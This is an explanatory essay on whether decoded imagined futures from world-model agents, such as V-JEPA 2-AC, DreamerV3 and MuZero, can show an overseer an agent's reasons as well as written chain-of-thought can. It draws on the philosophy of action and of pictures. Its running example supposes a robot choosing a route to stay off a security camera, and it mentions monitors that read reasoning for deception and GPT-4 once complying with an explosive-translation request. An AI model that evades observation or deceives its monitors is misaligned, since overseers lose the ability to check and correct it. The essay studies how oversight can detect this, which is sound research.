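# Whether an AI agent's rendered imagined futures reveal its reasons as verbal reasoning does

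## How agents predict the future and how models reason in words

An AI agent is a system that takes in observations, such as camera images or text, and chooses actions. Some agents choose with the help of a world model, a learned model that predicts how a situation will develop, usually given the agent's actions. For example, a robot can use a world model to estimate, before moving, where a cup would end up if its arm moved left. Engineers can often turn these predictions into images or video. Other agents, mostly ones built on large language models, write out intermediate steps in words before they act. Both the video and the text look like records of why the agent acted as it did. Accurate records of this kind would help an overseer, a person or program that checks the agent's behaviour.

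*World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) defines a world model by its function, which is to predict how the parts of a situation that matter for a task may change, given what has happened so far and perhaps some candidate actions. The prediction can consist of pixels, object positions, learned features or only expected rewards, and it doesn't have to be turned back into an image. According to *From World Models to World Action Models* (Zhang, Zeng and Zhang, 2026), a world model needs a planner or controller alongside it to act. The part of an agent that outputs actions is generally called the policy.

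### From a camera image to a picture of the future

V-JEPA 2-AC, a Meta model that controls a robot arm, is a good example to follow because its steps are clearly separated. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works.

A camera frame enters as 256 by 256 pixels with three colour values each, or 196,608 numbers. A network called an encoder converts the frame into a latent state, the list of numbers a network uses to represent a situation. Here the latent state is a grid of 16 by 16 cells with 1,408 numbers per cell, or 360,448 in all. It contains more numbers than the frame, but training encourages the encoder to leave out detail that nobody could predict, such as the exact place of every leaf on a tree. The numbers have no labels, and a person cannot interpret them directly.

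A second network, the predictor, takes the latent state, the current position of the arm and a proposed action. The action is seven numbers: three for the change in the hand's position, three for its orientation and one for the gripper. The predictor outputs the latent state it expects at the next frame. Feeding that output back in with another action gives the state after that, and repeating this produces a sequence of predicted states called a rollout. Small errors add up, so later states are less reliable.

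To make the predicted future visible, Assran and colleagues trained a decoder, a network that turns latent states into images. They trained it to reconstruct real frames of robot videos from their encodings, then applied it to the predicted states. The result is a rendered future, which is a rollout shown as images or video. In one demonstration, they ran the same arm movements through the predictor twice, once with the gripper closed and once with it open. The cup stayed where it was in the open-gripper frames, as a real cup would.

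The part of the system that picks the robot's actions uses the predicted latent states and never the decoded frames, so deleting the decoder would not change how the arm moves. This is typical of the design family, known as joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPA). *Probing the Latent World* (2026) describes the deliberate absence of a pixel decoder as a central property of such models, and says it removes the output that an observer could otherwise use to inspect what the encoder has learned.

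A decoder added later can also contribute material of its own. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) built a larger successor to V-JEPA 2-AC and trained a decoder for it purely for visualization. The latent states cover one video frame in four. The decoder generates the other three, so some of the motion in the video comes from the decoder rather than the world model.

### Predicting in order to train a policy

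Agents put predictions to quite different uses, and the use determines whether any imagined future exists at the moment of action.

DreamerV3 uses its world model for training. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) applied the agent to more than 150 tasks, including collecting diamonds in the video game Minecraft. The agent learns by reinforcement learning, trying actions and receiving numerical rewards. Its latent state at time t consists of a memory hₜ, computed from the previous state and action, and an encoding zₜ of the current image. During imagination there is no image, so the model predicts zₜ from hₜ alone. It also predicts the reward and whether the episode continues from each imagined state.

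Two further networks learn from these rollouts. The actor is the policy. The critic estimates how much reward will follow from a given state. Starting from states in stored experience, the world model and the actor together produce imagined rollouts with a horizon of 16 steps, and each step gets a score:

Rₜ = rₜ + γcₜ[(1 − λ)vₜ + λRₜ₊₁]

Here rₜ is the predicted reward, cₜ is 1 if the episode continues and 0 if it ends, vₜ is the critic's estimate, and γ, set to 0.997, makes distant rewards count slightly less. The weight λ sets how much the score depends on the rest of the rollout rather than on the critic. Training then makes the actor more likely to choose actions that scored higher than the critic's estimate.

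DreamerV3 has a decoder, and it matters more than V-JEPA 2-AC's. Reconstructing images during training forces useful information into the latent state. When Hafner and colleagues stopped the reconstruction signal from shaping the latent states, performance suffered more than when they blocked the reward and value signals. But the actor and critic still take latent states as input, and when the trained agent plays, it samples each action straight from the actor, "without lookahead planning".

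So DreamerV3 did not imagine any future when it chose to dig down rather than sideways. The rollouts that shaped its policy took place during training. An overseer could easily run the world model forward from that moment and decode the frames, and the video might be a fair forecast of where the policy leads, but it would come from a new computation that played no part in the choice. The same is true of its successor, Dreamer 4. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) reports that Dreamer 4 learned to obtain diamonds from recorded gameplay alone, by practising inside its world model instead of the real game.

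### Predicting in order to choose an action

Other agents run their world model every time they act. DeepMind's MuZero is the best-known example. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, gave it three functions. The first encodes the board or screen as a hidden state (their term for a latent state). The second takes a hidden state and a hypothetical move and returns the next hidden state and the immediate reward. The third takes a hidden state and returns promising moves and an estimate of how well the game will turn out. A tree search calls these functions repeatedly to follow different lines of play, returning more often to those that look good. MuZero ran 800 simulations per search in board games and 50 in Atari games, then picked a move with probability proportional to how often the search had visited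 it.

Hundreds of these imagined futures feed into each choice, but they contain no pictures. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained the hidden states only to predict rewards, values and moves, and didn't require them to retain enough information to reconstruct the board. A decoder might recover something of the board from them, but the training doesn't guarantee it.

Knowing that an agent searched also doesn't show how much a given action depended on the search. In Atari, MuZero played well even with a single simulation, which amounts to following the policy network's first suggestion. Schrittwieser and colleagues took this to mean that the network had absorbed the benefits of search during training. Extra search improved play much more in Go.

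V-JEPA 2-AC scores candidate actions instead of building a tree. A person supplies a goal image, say of the arm holding the cup, and the encoder turns it into a latent state z_goal. The planner then looks for the actions a₁ to a_T that minimise

‖P(a₁, …, a_T; s, z) − z_goal‖₁

where z is the current latent state, s is the arm's position, P is the state that the predictor expects after those actions, and the bars stand for the sum of absolute differences, number by number. The search is simple. The planner draws 800 random candidates, keeps the ten best, draws new candidates around those and repeats, for ten rounds in all. The robot carries out the first action, looks again and starts over.

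In the manipulation experiments, the planner predicted only one action ahead, so the "imagined future" behind each movement was a single step long. For picking up and placing an object, people supplied two intermediate goal images as well as the final one. RoboJEPA uses only an image of the finished task. On a real arm, its largest version, with 8 billion parameters, succeeded in 67% of grasping attempts, 50% of lifts and 27% of pick-and-place attempts.

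Speed is one reason to plan without pictures. Assran and colleagues also planned with Cosmos, a video-generation model from NVIDIA, which took four minutes per action with 80 candidates per round. V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds with 800. V-JEPA 2-AC placed the cup in 80% of trials and Cosmos in none. But each task had only ten trials and Cosmos had a tenth as many candidates, so the comparison is better evidence about speed than about which kind of prediction is better.

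### Predicting video along with the actions

A world action model (WAM) is a robot policy built on a video model and trained to predict future video as well as actions. Most WAMs work by denoising, in which the network starts from random noise and removes it in steps until a clean video or sequence of arm movements is left. Designs differ in how the video and the actions depend on each other.

In joint generation, the network denoises video and actions together. *OpenWAM* (2026), a framework for comparing such designs, specifies that each stream can use the other's unfinished prediction. DreamZero, the robot policy that *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) introduces, uses joint generation. A shared network predicts future frames and actions, and separate decoders output them. After the robot moves, real camera images replace the predicted ones in the model's memory, which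 keeps errors from accumulating.

In video-then-action designs, the model finishes its video first and then works out actions to match. The second stage is often an inverse dynamics model, a network that takes the present image and a desired future image and returns the movements that lead from one to the other. Zhang and colleagues describe this arrangement as modular and interpretable. It is also the most appealing design for an overseer, because the video exists before the action and is used to produce it. However, *OpenWAM* trains the action stage on real recorded video and gives it generated video only at run time.

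*OpenWAM* also includes two arrangements that give reason for caution about robot videos in general. One generates the actions first and the video afterwards, so the video cannot have influenced the actions. The other generates both at once, with no information passing between them. A viewer who sees only the finished clip cannot tell which arrangement produced it.

Many recent WAMs generate no future video at run time, again to save computation. *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?* (2026) explains that the video part is the larger network and has to process a far longer sequence than the action part. The study calls WAMs that skip the future video "latent" and those that generate it "explicit". The model in *Fast-WAM* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) is a clear example of a latent WAM. During training, it learns to predict both video and actions, but the action part never has access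 to the future frames. At run time, the video network processes the current image once, and the action part uses the result to produce movements, with a delay of 190 milliseconds. An engineer could have the video part generate a future anyway, but this would not change the actions.

Some policies stop halfway, using features from inside a video model without generating a finished video. Zhang and colleagues consider this harder to inspect than an explicit visual plan. Other policies generate futures to compare options. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), Cosmos Policy predicts future images and their value, and uses these predictions to evaluate candidate actions.

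The label "world action model" (WAM) is therefore a poor guide to what happened on a particular run. Zhang and colleagues define a WAM as a policy that couples action generation with the prediction of observations during inference (while the robot is acting). But one of the types they list uses video prediction in training and can remove it afterwards. Even when the video does come first, only an experiment can show whether the robot's actions depend on what it depicts.

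### Reasoning in words

A language model produces text piece by piece, and everything it has written so far becomes input for the next piece. A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps a model writes before it answers or acts. The technique became widely known in 2022, when researchers at Google showed that language models solved more arithmetic problems if their prompts contained examples solved step by step. Developers have since trained models to write such steps unprompted, often at great length.

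Suppose a warehouse agent has to collect twelve boxes. Before it sends a command, it might write, "Shelf A has seven boxes and shelf B has nine. Neither is enough alone. B is closer, so I'll take nine there and then three from A." It then sends the command to drive to shelf B. Writing the text lets the model work out that three boxes remain and use that number later. A supervisor can also follow the text, which includes an option the agent did not take (starting at A) and a reason for the one it did, though such sentences may not match the computation that produced the command.

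Robots can also have chains of thought. A vision-language-action model is a policy that maps images and instructions directly to movements. *Agentic Robotics* (Hu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites Gemini Robotics 1.5 as one that incorporates reasoning. The paper cites it alongside DreamZero, which predicts video.

### Planning without language

The comparison between pictures and words would be a technical curiosity if every capable agent wrote its reasoning down. One influential research programme aims at agents that need not. In a 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, the computer scientist Yann LeCun, then at Meta, proposed an architecture in which an actor module suggests a sequence of actions, a world model predicts the resulting latent states, and a cost module scores them. The actor adjusts its suggestion until the cost is as low as it can get. Language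 has no necessary place in this loop. LeCun's JEPA is the proposed way to build the world model: encode the present and the next observation, predict the second encoding from the first, and train on the difference. (This has a trap, which the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) spells out. An encoder that outputs zero for everything makes prediction trivially easy, so training needs some safeguard against it.)

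V-JEPA 2, which LeCun co-authored, and RoboJEPA build on this proposal. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) only partly accepts the proposal's rejection of pixels. It agrees that perfect reconstruction should not be the goal, but values reconstruction for finding out what information a latent state has lost.

LeCun and other advocates describe systems of this kind as steerable and safe. They argue that the agent can only do what minimises its cost, and that designers write the cost. Designers can change the task by changing one term and add other terms as guardrails, such as a penalty for predicted states in which a person gets hurt. A language model that produces one word after another has no comparable place to put such a rule. The argument has some force, but the robots built so far hardly test it, because the cost that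 V-JEPA 2-AC and RoboJEPA minimise has a single term, the distance to the goal image. V-JEPA 2-AC also limits each movement to about 13 centimetres, and the stated reason is that larger movements were rare in the training data.

Much of the current oversight of AI agents relies on text. Developers use a second model to check an agent's chain of thought for signs of cheating or deception, and investigators read the same text when something has gone wrong. An agent that plans in latent space instead produces latent states, scores and, if someone trains a decoder, pictures of what it predicted. Can an overseer learn from those pictures why the agent acted, what it expected and valued, and which alternatives it rejected, as well as from written reasoning?

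## What an agent's reasons consist of

A household robot has to carry a tray of full glasses from the pantry to the dining room. The shorter route goes through the kitchen, where the floor is wet and a security camera is running, but the robot takes the hall. It may have done so because it would probably have slipped in the kitchen, or because the camera would have filmed it. Its movements are the same either way. An overseer would be content with the first reason but alarmed by the second. Inspecting the kitchen would not show which one the robot acted on, because the wet floor and the camera are both there.

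### Justification, motive and cause

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes reasons that favour an action, reasons that motivate the agent and reasons that explain what the agent did. Its example is Othello, who kills Desdemona because Iago has persuaded him that she is unfaithful. She is innocent, so her conduct gives him no grounds even for anger. Her supposed infidelity motivates him, and his belief in it explains what he does.

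The wet floor is a reason for the robot to take the hall, whatever its actual motive. An overseer who finds the puddle and concludes that the robot behaved well has found a justification, but still doesn't know why the robot turned. Conversely, if the robot mistook a dry, shiny floor for a wet one, nothing justified the detour, but the robot's expectation of slipping would still explain it.

Some explanations contain no reason. If a worn wheel pulls the robot sideways into the hall, the wheel explains the route, and the robot had no reason for taking it. Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, gives a human example: "I knocked the cup off the table because I was startled" answers the question "Why?" without giving a reason for acting. Every movement the robot makes also has a mechanical cause, such as a current in a motor, and the motor works the same way whether the robot is avoiding the puddle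 or the camera. To tell which one it is avoiding, an overseer has to know what the robot expected and what it favoured.

### Belief, desire and the word "because"

The best-known account of how reasons explain actions comes from a 1963 essay by the philosopher Donald Davidson, which opens his *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). Davidson holds that an agent who acts for a reason has a "pro attitude" towards actions of some kind and a belief that this action is of that kind. He calls this pair the primary reason for the action. Pro attitudes include desires, moral principles, social conventions and passing whims. Someone might pull weeds because they want a beautiful lawn and believe that weeding will help.

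Davidson points out that people sometimes have one reason for doing something but do it for another, so a matching belief and desire are not enough to explain an action. The robot might disfavour both spills and being on camera, and expect both in the kitchen. Both belief-and-desire pairs would then fit its route, but possibly only one of them led to the choice. Davidson concluded that a primary reason explains an action by causing it. Many of his contemporaries, including Anscombe, thought that reasons explain in some other way, for instance by fitting the action into a familiar pattern of goals and conventions. Davidson replied that such a pattern includes both the reason and the action but does not explain how they are connected. For an overseer, this means that a record can list true beliefs and plausible preferences and still be wrong about why the agent acted.

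Later philosophers have disputed parts of this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few now think that motivating reasons are mental states, since Othello deliberates about Desdemona and not about his own beliefs. Hieronymi (2011), in *Reasons for Action*, argues that Davidson's answer has made it harder to see where the agent's own reasons belong in the explanation. These disputes are about what kind of thing a reason is, and an overseer should collect much the same evidence whether the robot's reason is the wet floor or its prediction of a slip.

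A definition of reasons for artificial agents can therefore stay close to Davidson's. An agent's reason for choosing an option is its expectation about what the option will lead to, together with its preference for that result over what the alternatives would lead to, where the choice depended on both. The agent does not have to be conscious to have reasons in this sense.

### What the agent intends and what it merely foresees

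In Anscombe's most famous example, a man working a pump is moving his arm up and down, pumping water, refilling a house's water supply and, because the water contains poison, poisoning the people who live there. These all describe the same activity. If someone keeps asking him "Why?", each answer tends to give the next description in the series. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises Anscombe's conclusion as the claim that actions are intentional only "under a description". For example, Oedipus intentionally struck a man without knowing the man was his father, so he struck his father unintentionally.

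The robot's trip also has many true descriptions. It is delivering glasses, crossing the hall, wearing down the carpet and staying out of the camera's view. A robot that cared only about the puddle would also stay out of view, so showing that the robot did this is easy but proves little about its reasons. An overseer needs to know whether it chose the route in order to stay out of view.

If the man at the pump did not know about the poison, he did not intentionally poison anyone. Anscombe also considers a man who knows about the poison but says he didn't care about it and was only doing his job. He foresees the deaths but does not pump in order to cause them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* illustrates the same distinction with two bombers. One kills civilians to weaken the enemy's resolve, while the other attacks a military target knowing that civilians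 nearby will die. Both can be equally certain of the same number of deaths, but only the first bomber's plan depends on them.

Predictions alone therefore cannot show what an agent intends. The robot's world model may correctly predict that the camera cannot see the hall, but that prediction may not have affected the robot's choice. A complete list of what the robot expected would include both its aims and the side effects, without distinguishing them.

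Anscombe suggests a way to separate them. Someone who does one thing to achieve another cannot keep that intention while accepting that the first will not lead to the second. Suppose the robot learns, before setting out, that the hall has a camera too. If it chose the hall to stay off camera, it no longer has that reason to go that way, but if it chose the hall to avoid slipping, it still has its reason.

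### A definition that experiments can test

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) turns this kind of thinking into a formal definition of intention. In its simplest form, an agent intends to cause an outcome with its action if another action would be just as good for the agent, provided that action were guaranteed to cause the outcome too. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob intends to get the money, because he would have no wish to start a fire if he could get the money without one. He does not intend to destroy the car, because he would still start the fire if the car were going to burn anyway.

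The full definition uses a causal model of the agent's situation and a utility, a number that represents how good an outcome is for the agent. In simplified notation, its central condition is

E[U | π] ≤ E[U | π′, with Y as it would be under π]

π is the policy the agent follows, π′ is an alternative, U is utility, E is the average over what might happen, and Y is a set of outcomes. The left side is the value of what the agent does. The right side is the value of the alternative if the outcomes in Y happened anyway. If the right side is at least as large, then securing Y explains why the agent prefers π. Y must also be minimal, meaning that no smaller set of outcomes would satisfy the inequality. Otherwise, carpet wear could count as intended just because someone had added it to a set that already satisfied the inequality.

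For the robot, π is the hall and π′ is the kitchen. Suppose first that Y is "the glasses arrive unspilled". If the robot was worried about slipping, the kitchen without the risk of spilling is better because it is shorter, so the condition holds. If the robot was avoiding the camera, the kitchen is still worse because the camera is still running, so the condition fails. If Y is instead "the robot stays off camera", the two results swap.

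Agents with several reasons complicate this. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018), which Ward and colleagues build on, describes a man called Louis who plants a bomb to kill two people, and who would do it to kill either one alone. If one victim were going to survive or die regardless of the bomb, he would still plant it to kill the other, so a test that considers one victim at a time would suggest that he intended neither death. Both definitions avoid this mistake by allowing Y to contain several outcomes. The robot could be in Louis's position. If the puddle and the camera are each enough to send it through the hall, it will change its route only if someone both mops the floor and covers the camera. An overseer who tried one change at a time would wrongly conclude that neither the puddle nor the camera mattered.

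Nobody can look up a robot's utility, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version, which fixes the outcome in the environment and checks whether the agent changes what it does. They apply it to agents that other researchers had trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. One agent had trained only on levels with the coin at the far right. When the researchers put the coin directly in front of it, the agent carried on to the end of the level, so getting the coin had not been a sufficient reason for its behaviour. Another agent, trained with coins in varied places, did change course. In levels with the coin at the far right, both agents would have appeared to be pursuing it.

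The behavioural version is guaranteed to agree with the original only for an agent that responds optimally to every change and switches policy only when it gains by doing so. Real robots don't meet these conditions. One might keep to the hall after someone has mopped the kitchen just because it did not detect the change.

An experimenter can also change more than they meant to. Ward and colleagues asked the language model GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making an explosive, and it complied. When the prompt added that the user already knew how to make the explosive, GPT-4 refused. Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended the user to learn how, because its behaviour changed once the user already knew. Ward and colleagues consider two other explanations. The extra sentence may have alerted the model to what the text was, or it may have shifted the balance between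 being helpful and avoiding harm. Similarly, covering the kitchen camera could lead the robot to expect that someone was about to work there, and it could change its route for that reason rather than because of the camera.

### Why this rather than that

All these tests compare what the agent did with something else it could have done, and the result can depend on which alternative the experimenter picks. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show this with a man choosing between two jobs. Each job pays $1,000, which is worth 5 units of utility to him, and requires effort that takes away 1 unit. The first would also impress his girlfriend, which is worth 3 units, and the second would please his parents, which is worth 2. He takes the first job, for a total of 7 units.

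Compared with not working, he intends both to earn the money and to impress his girlfriend. Getting only one of these without working would be worth less than 7, but getting both would be worth 8. Compared with taking the second job, he intends only to impress his girlfriend. The money doesn't explain this choice because both jobs pay the same. The second job would be worth 9 if it also impressed her.

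*Contrastive Intentions* argues that an intention relates an agent to both an action and an alternative, whereas the usual view includes only the agent and the action. Whether or not that is right about intention in general, it fits the way people ask for explanations. "Why did the robot go through the hall?" could mean "rather than staying in the pantry", and the answer is that people were waiting for their drinks. It could also mean "rather than through the kitchen". Then the waiting guests don't explain the choice, since both routes lead to them, and the answer has to mention a difference between the routes. The overseer's worry about the camera is a question of this second type. Answering it requires some information about how the kitchen compared, so a record that describes only the hall is not enough, however accurate it is.

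### Five questions for any record

An overseer can use the parts of a reason to ask five questions of any record, whether text, images or numbers. The first two are what the agent expected and what it aimed at, which correspond to Davidson's belief and desire. The third is which features of the situation counted, which follows from Anscombe's point about descriptions. The fourth is which options the agent rejected, because a reason needs a contrast. The fifth is what would have changed the choice, which tests the "because" that Davidson insisted on. The table gives the answers for the two simplest robots, each with a single reason for preferring the hall.

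| Question | If the wet floor was the reason | If the camera was the reason |
|---|---|---|
| What did the agent expect? | A probable slip in the kitchen and a safe crossing of the hall | To be on camera in the kitchen and off camera in the hall |
| What did it aim at? | Delivering the glasses without a spill | Delivering the glasses off camera |
| Which features counted? | The water on the floor | The camera |
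| Which options did it reject, and why? | The kitchen, because of the risk of slipping | The kitchen, because of the filming |
| What would have changed its choice? | A dry kitchen floor | A covered kitchen camera, or a second camera in the hall |

*Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning through Introspective Explanations* (Wenninghoff, 2024) proposes showing developers an agent's imagined future to explain its behaviour. A prototype built on DreamerV3 runs the world model and the policy forward until the model predicts that the agent has reached its goal, then displays the resulting images. These could help answer the first two questions, for example by showing a developer that the agent's imagined path ends somewhere other than the intended goal. But the prototype follows a single path, so it shows little about the options the agent rejected. Wenninghoff also notes that it is hard to tell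 an agent with a long-term plan from one that reacts until it reaches a familiar state. Imagined futures might help with this, although DreamerV3's are forecasts, not plans it consulted when choosing its actions.

An engineer might train a decoder on a robot's latent states and find that they contain the position of the camera. Roy, Kim and Rabinowitz, in *Explainability Via Causal Self-Talk* (2022), warn that a decoder shows only that information is present, not whether the agent's behaviour uses it. They trained agents to find labelled ducks in a virtual building and gave them a decoder that reported where the agent thought each duck was. Editing such a report cannot redirect the agent, because the report is not one of its inputs. Feeding the report back into the agent brought no measurable improvement either, which they attributed to the agent's memory already holding the same information.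 They then sometimes replaced the memory with an earlier version during training, so that the agent had to rely on the report. They found that agents trained this way could give faithful explanations of their behaviour.

### Can an imitator have reasons?

Many robot policies are networks trained to copy human demonstrations. Someone might object that such a network's behavior has causes but no reasons. People carried trays around wet floors, and the network learned to output similar movements when the camera image looked similar. On this view, that fully explains the behavior, and it makes no sense to ask what the robot aimed at.

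A human example from philosophy supports the objection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a person who is simply disposed to turn on radios and sees nothing good about doing so. This person doesn't seem to act for a reason. A network that turns towards the hall whenever it detects a shiny floor could be like this person. Ward and colleagues concede that their behavioural definition covers a very broad range of systems, and say it suits a system better the more that system resembles a rational agent.

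The objection is right about some networks, but knowing that a network was trained by imitation isn't enough to tell which ones. One test is to put tight lids on the glasses. A robot that only reacts to shiny floors will still take the hall, whereas one that has learned to prevent spills has less reason to make the detour. If the demonstrations included lidded glasses, the network might have copied that behaviour as well, so the most informative tests use situations that the demonstrators never met. If the network adapts sensibly in those situations, that is evidence of something that works like an aim. Failure to adapt is weaker evidence against one, since the network may have the aim but lack the skill.

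The five questions still have answers when the robot has no aim. The shine on the floor was the feature that counted, a matt floor would have changed the choice, and the robot was not aiming at anything. A written explanation such as "I took the hall to protect the glasses" would be false of the network, even if it was true of the people it copied. In the camera version, if the demonstrators disliked being on film, the network may have learned to turn away from cameras without aiming to stay unobserved. It would still turn away from cameras in other houses, so an overseer needs to find the trigger even when it has no motive behind it.

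## What a picture of the future can and cannot express

Suppose the tray-carrying robot can explain its detour in two ways. It can write, "I took the hall because I would probably have slipped on the wet kitchen floor and spilled the drinks." Or it can supply a rendered future, such as a frame that shows the robot halfway down the hall with the tray level and the glasses full. Even if the frame is an excellent forecast, a robot that took the hall to stay off camera would expect the same crossing and could supply the same frame.

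This could be a quirk of the example, or it could be true of pictures in general. The argument for the general claim goes like this:

1. Giving a reason for an action takes negation, comparison, conditionals and purpose.
2. A picture settles only how things look.
3. How things look does not express a negation, a comparison, a conditional or a purpose.
4. So a picture alone does not state a reason.

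The robot's sentence has all four ingredients. It contrasts the hall with the kitchen, describes what would have happened if the robot had gone through the kitchen, and implies that the robot's goal was to avoid spilling the drinks.

### How little a reason needs

People often give reasons without expressing a negation, comparison, conditional or purpose. A waiter who has walked around the kitchen instead of through it can explain why by pointing at the floor and saying "Wet". The listener supplies these missing parts, knowing which route the waiter avoided and that people want to avoid slipping.

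A photograph of the puddle would work just as well. In *Pictures Have Propositional Content*, Grzankowski describes someone who is asked how the weather was on a trip and replies by holding up a phone with a photo of gloom and rain. The photo works as an answer because the person chose it for that purpose.

Nobody picked the hall frame to answer "Why not the kitchen?", and it doesn't show the puddle. An engineer could build a system that does pick frames to answer questions. A close-up of the puddle would then suggest that the robot was worried about slipping, and a close-up of the camera that it was worried about being filmed. But most of the explanation would come from the choice of frame, and the overseer would need to know how the system made that choice. The conclusion needs the word "alone" because negation and the rest belong to the explanation the listener ends up with, and the signs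 that convey it can leave a lot to context.

### What fixes the content of an image

The claim that a picture settles only how things look has a precise version. Greenberg (2021), in *The Iconic-Symbolic Spectrum*, states it for photographs and other pictures that follow the geometry of a camera:

content of P ⊆ {(w, v) : proj(w, v) = P}

Here P is the picture, w is a possible situation, v is a viewpoint within it, and proj is the projection that turns a three-dimensional scene into a flat image. The picture's content includes only situations that would look like P from that viewpoint. The symbol ⊆ allows other facts, such as who made the picture and how, to narrow the content further.

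The best-known example of how a projection can fit more than one situation comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), which points out that an image of a man climbing a mountain looks just like an image of a man sliding backwards down it. So thinking of a climber can't simply consist in having an image that resembles one. This is an objection to the long-held view that mental images give language its meaning, which most philosophers turned against in the 20th century, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Imagery*. A frame of the robot in the hall doorway is ambiguous in the same way, since the robot might be entering the hall or backing out of it.

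Jerry Fodor took this further in 1975 by asking readers to look at a flat figure like a pinwheel and form a mental image of it. With a little prompting, most people can see the figure as a cube. Their mental image resembled a cube before they noticed, so resemblance doesn't determine even which three-dimensional shape an image represents. Fodor concluded that an image refers to something only under a description that the thinker attaches to it. If he is right, a rendered future also needs such a description to refer to anything.

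Langland-Hassan replies in *On the Ambiguity of Imagery and Particularity of Imaginings* that a word's form does even less than an image's to fix what it represents. Nothing in the shape of the letters c-u-b-e connects them to cubes; conventions of use do, without a further sentence attached to the word. History and use could fix the content of an image in the same way. A mental image might be of a cube, for example, because states of that kind helped our ancestors deal with cubes rather than pinwheels.

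This reply works well for rendered futures. V-JEPA 2-AC's decoder learned to reconstruct real frames of robot videos, so there is good reason to read a cup-like patch in its output as a cup. The ambiguity of images therefore doesn't rule out a rendered future having definite content without words, but it does mean that a viewer has to know something about where the picture came from to identify that content.

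According to Langland-Hassan, though, an image alone cannot represent a particular individual, whatever its history. Every part of an image represents some part of the scene as being some way, so no part can function as a name. We can point at any spot in a photo of the Canadian prime minister and ask which part of the prime minister it shows, but it makes no sense to ask this about the "P" in "Prime Minister". An image is more like the phrase "a bright red tomato", which fits many tomatoes. The same image could be used to imagine Harry's new Corvette or Jennifer's identical one.

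Munro and Strohminger, whom Langland-Hassan argues against, describe someone who sees Trinity College after being told that it is King's College. They argue that when this person later pictures "King's" on fire, the image is of Trinity, because it came from seeing Trinity. Philosophers also disagree about what makes a portrait a portrait of a given person. Wittgenstein held that an intention does, while Nelson Goodman held that the painted surface and the conventions of the pictorial system do, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Depiction* (2017).

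A frame can show a woman in a green coat at the kitchen door, but the same frame would fit both "Alice will be there" and "someone who looks like that will be there". The difference could matter to an overseer if the robot were avoiding one particular guest. In practice, the overseer could often settle the question by checking whom the robot had just seen.

More often, the viewer reads too much into the picture. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes John Kulvicki's distinction between a picture's "bare bones" content, its colours and shapes, and its "fleshed out" content, which includes the kinds of things a viewer recognises. A pale, shiny patch on kitchen tiles could be water, polish or a sheet of plastic. Calling it a puddle fleshes out the content, and calling it slippery adds more. An overseer who sees a puddle in a rendered frame may assume that the robot expected to slip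 there, but the robot may have had no such expectation.

### The trouble with "not"

The communication scholar Sol Worth wrote in 1981 that "pictures can't say ain't." *When we say no we mean no* (Giora, Heruti and colleagues, 2009) cites this as the generally accepted view of visual communication.

Grzankowski explains why it is plausible that pictures cannot depict negation. The obvious way for a painter to depict a thing as not green is to paint it another colour, such as red. But if painting it red depicts it as not green, then it also depicts it as not blue, not yellow and not any of countless other things. Similarly, a painter who leaves unicorns out of a landscape has not depicted that there are no unicorns.

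Suppose a rendered frame shows a bare hall wall. Under Greenberg's formula, the frame is wrong if a camera hangs there, so an overseer who trusts the frame can infer that the wall has no camera. The overseer can equally infer that it has no clock or ladder, and nothing in the frame marks any of these absences as important. For the robot that wants to stay unobserved, the missing camera is the only reason to choose the hall. The sentence "The hall has no camera" singles out that absence. This is the most serious limit on pictures as records of reasons, because the overseer cannot tell from them which features mattered to the robot's choice.

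"Or" is similarly hard to picture. Grzankowski quotes Richard Heck's observation that no map is the disjunction of two people's mental maps of a city. Tim Crane adds that nobody can assert anything with a picture alone. A clip of glasses smashing on the kitchen floor could be a forecast, a fear or a goal. The words "the glasses smash" are also ambiguous, but a writer can add "I expect", "I'm afraid" or "if".

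Crane and Mark Sainsbury conclude from such limits that pictures don't have propositional content, the true-or-false content that beliefs and statements have. Grzankowski disagrees. Researchers have alleged that Pirahã, a language of the Amazon, lacks words for certain numbers. A language like that could not express that there are fifteen coins on a table, but its sentences would still be true or false. Grzankowski also uses one of Crane's examples against him. Someone holds up Jacques-Louis David's painting of Napoleon's coronation and says, "This is not how it was." Grzankowski argues that the "not" must apply to a proposition.

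A critic could reply that "this" just points at the picture's content, and that only the speaker's sentence expresses a proposition. Grzankowski answers with the example of a picture of a man jumping over a moving car. If someone looks at it and says "That's possible", they seem to mean that it is possible that the man jumps over the car, so the picture must already have supplied that proposition.

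This is a good defence of pictures. If rendered futures have content of this kind, they can be right or wrong, and an overseer can check them against what happens. But Grzankowski grants, at least for the sake of argument, that depiction alone can't express a negation, and the argument about reasons depends only on that claim. The hall frame can be true of the hall without expressing anything about why the robot preferred it.

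Westerhoff (2005), in *Logical Relations between Pictures*, makes a bolder attempt. He defines logical operations on pictures directly, without first translating them into sentences. On his account, one or more pictures imply another if they already contain all the information in it. The other operations follow from this. For pictures A and B in a collection:

- The disjunction of A and B is the weakest picture that implies everything that A and B both imply.
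- The negation of A is the weakest picture that, together with A, implies every picture in the collection.
- The hypothetical of A and B is the weakest picture that, together with A, implies B.

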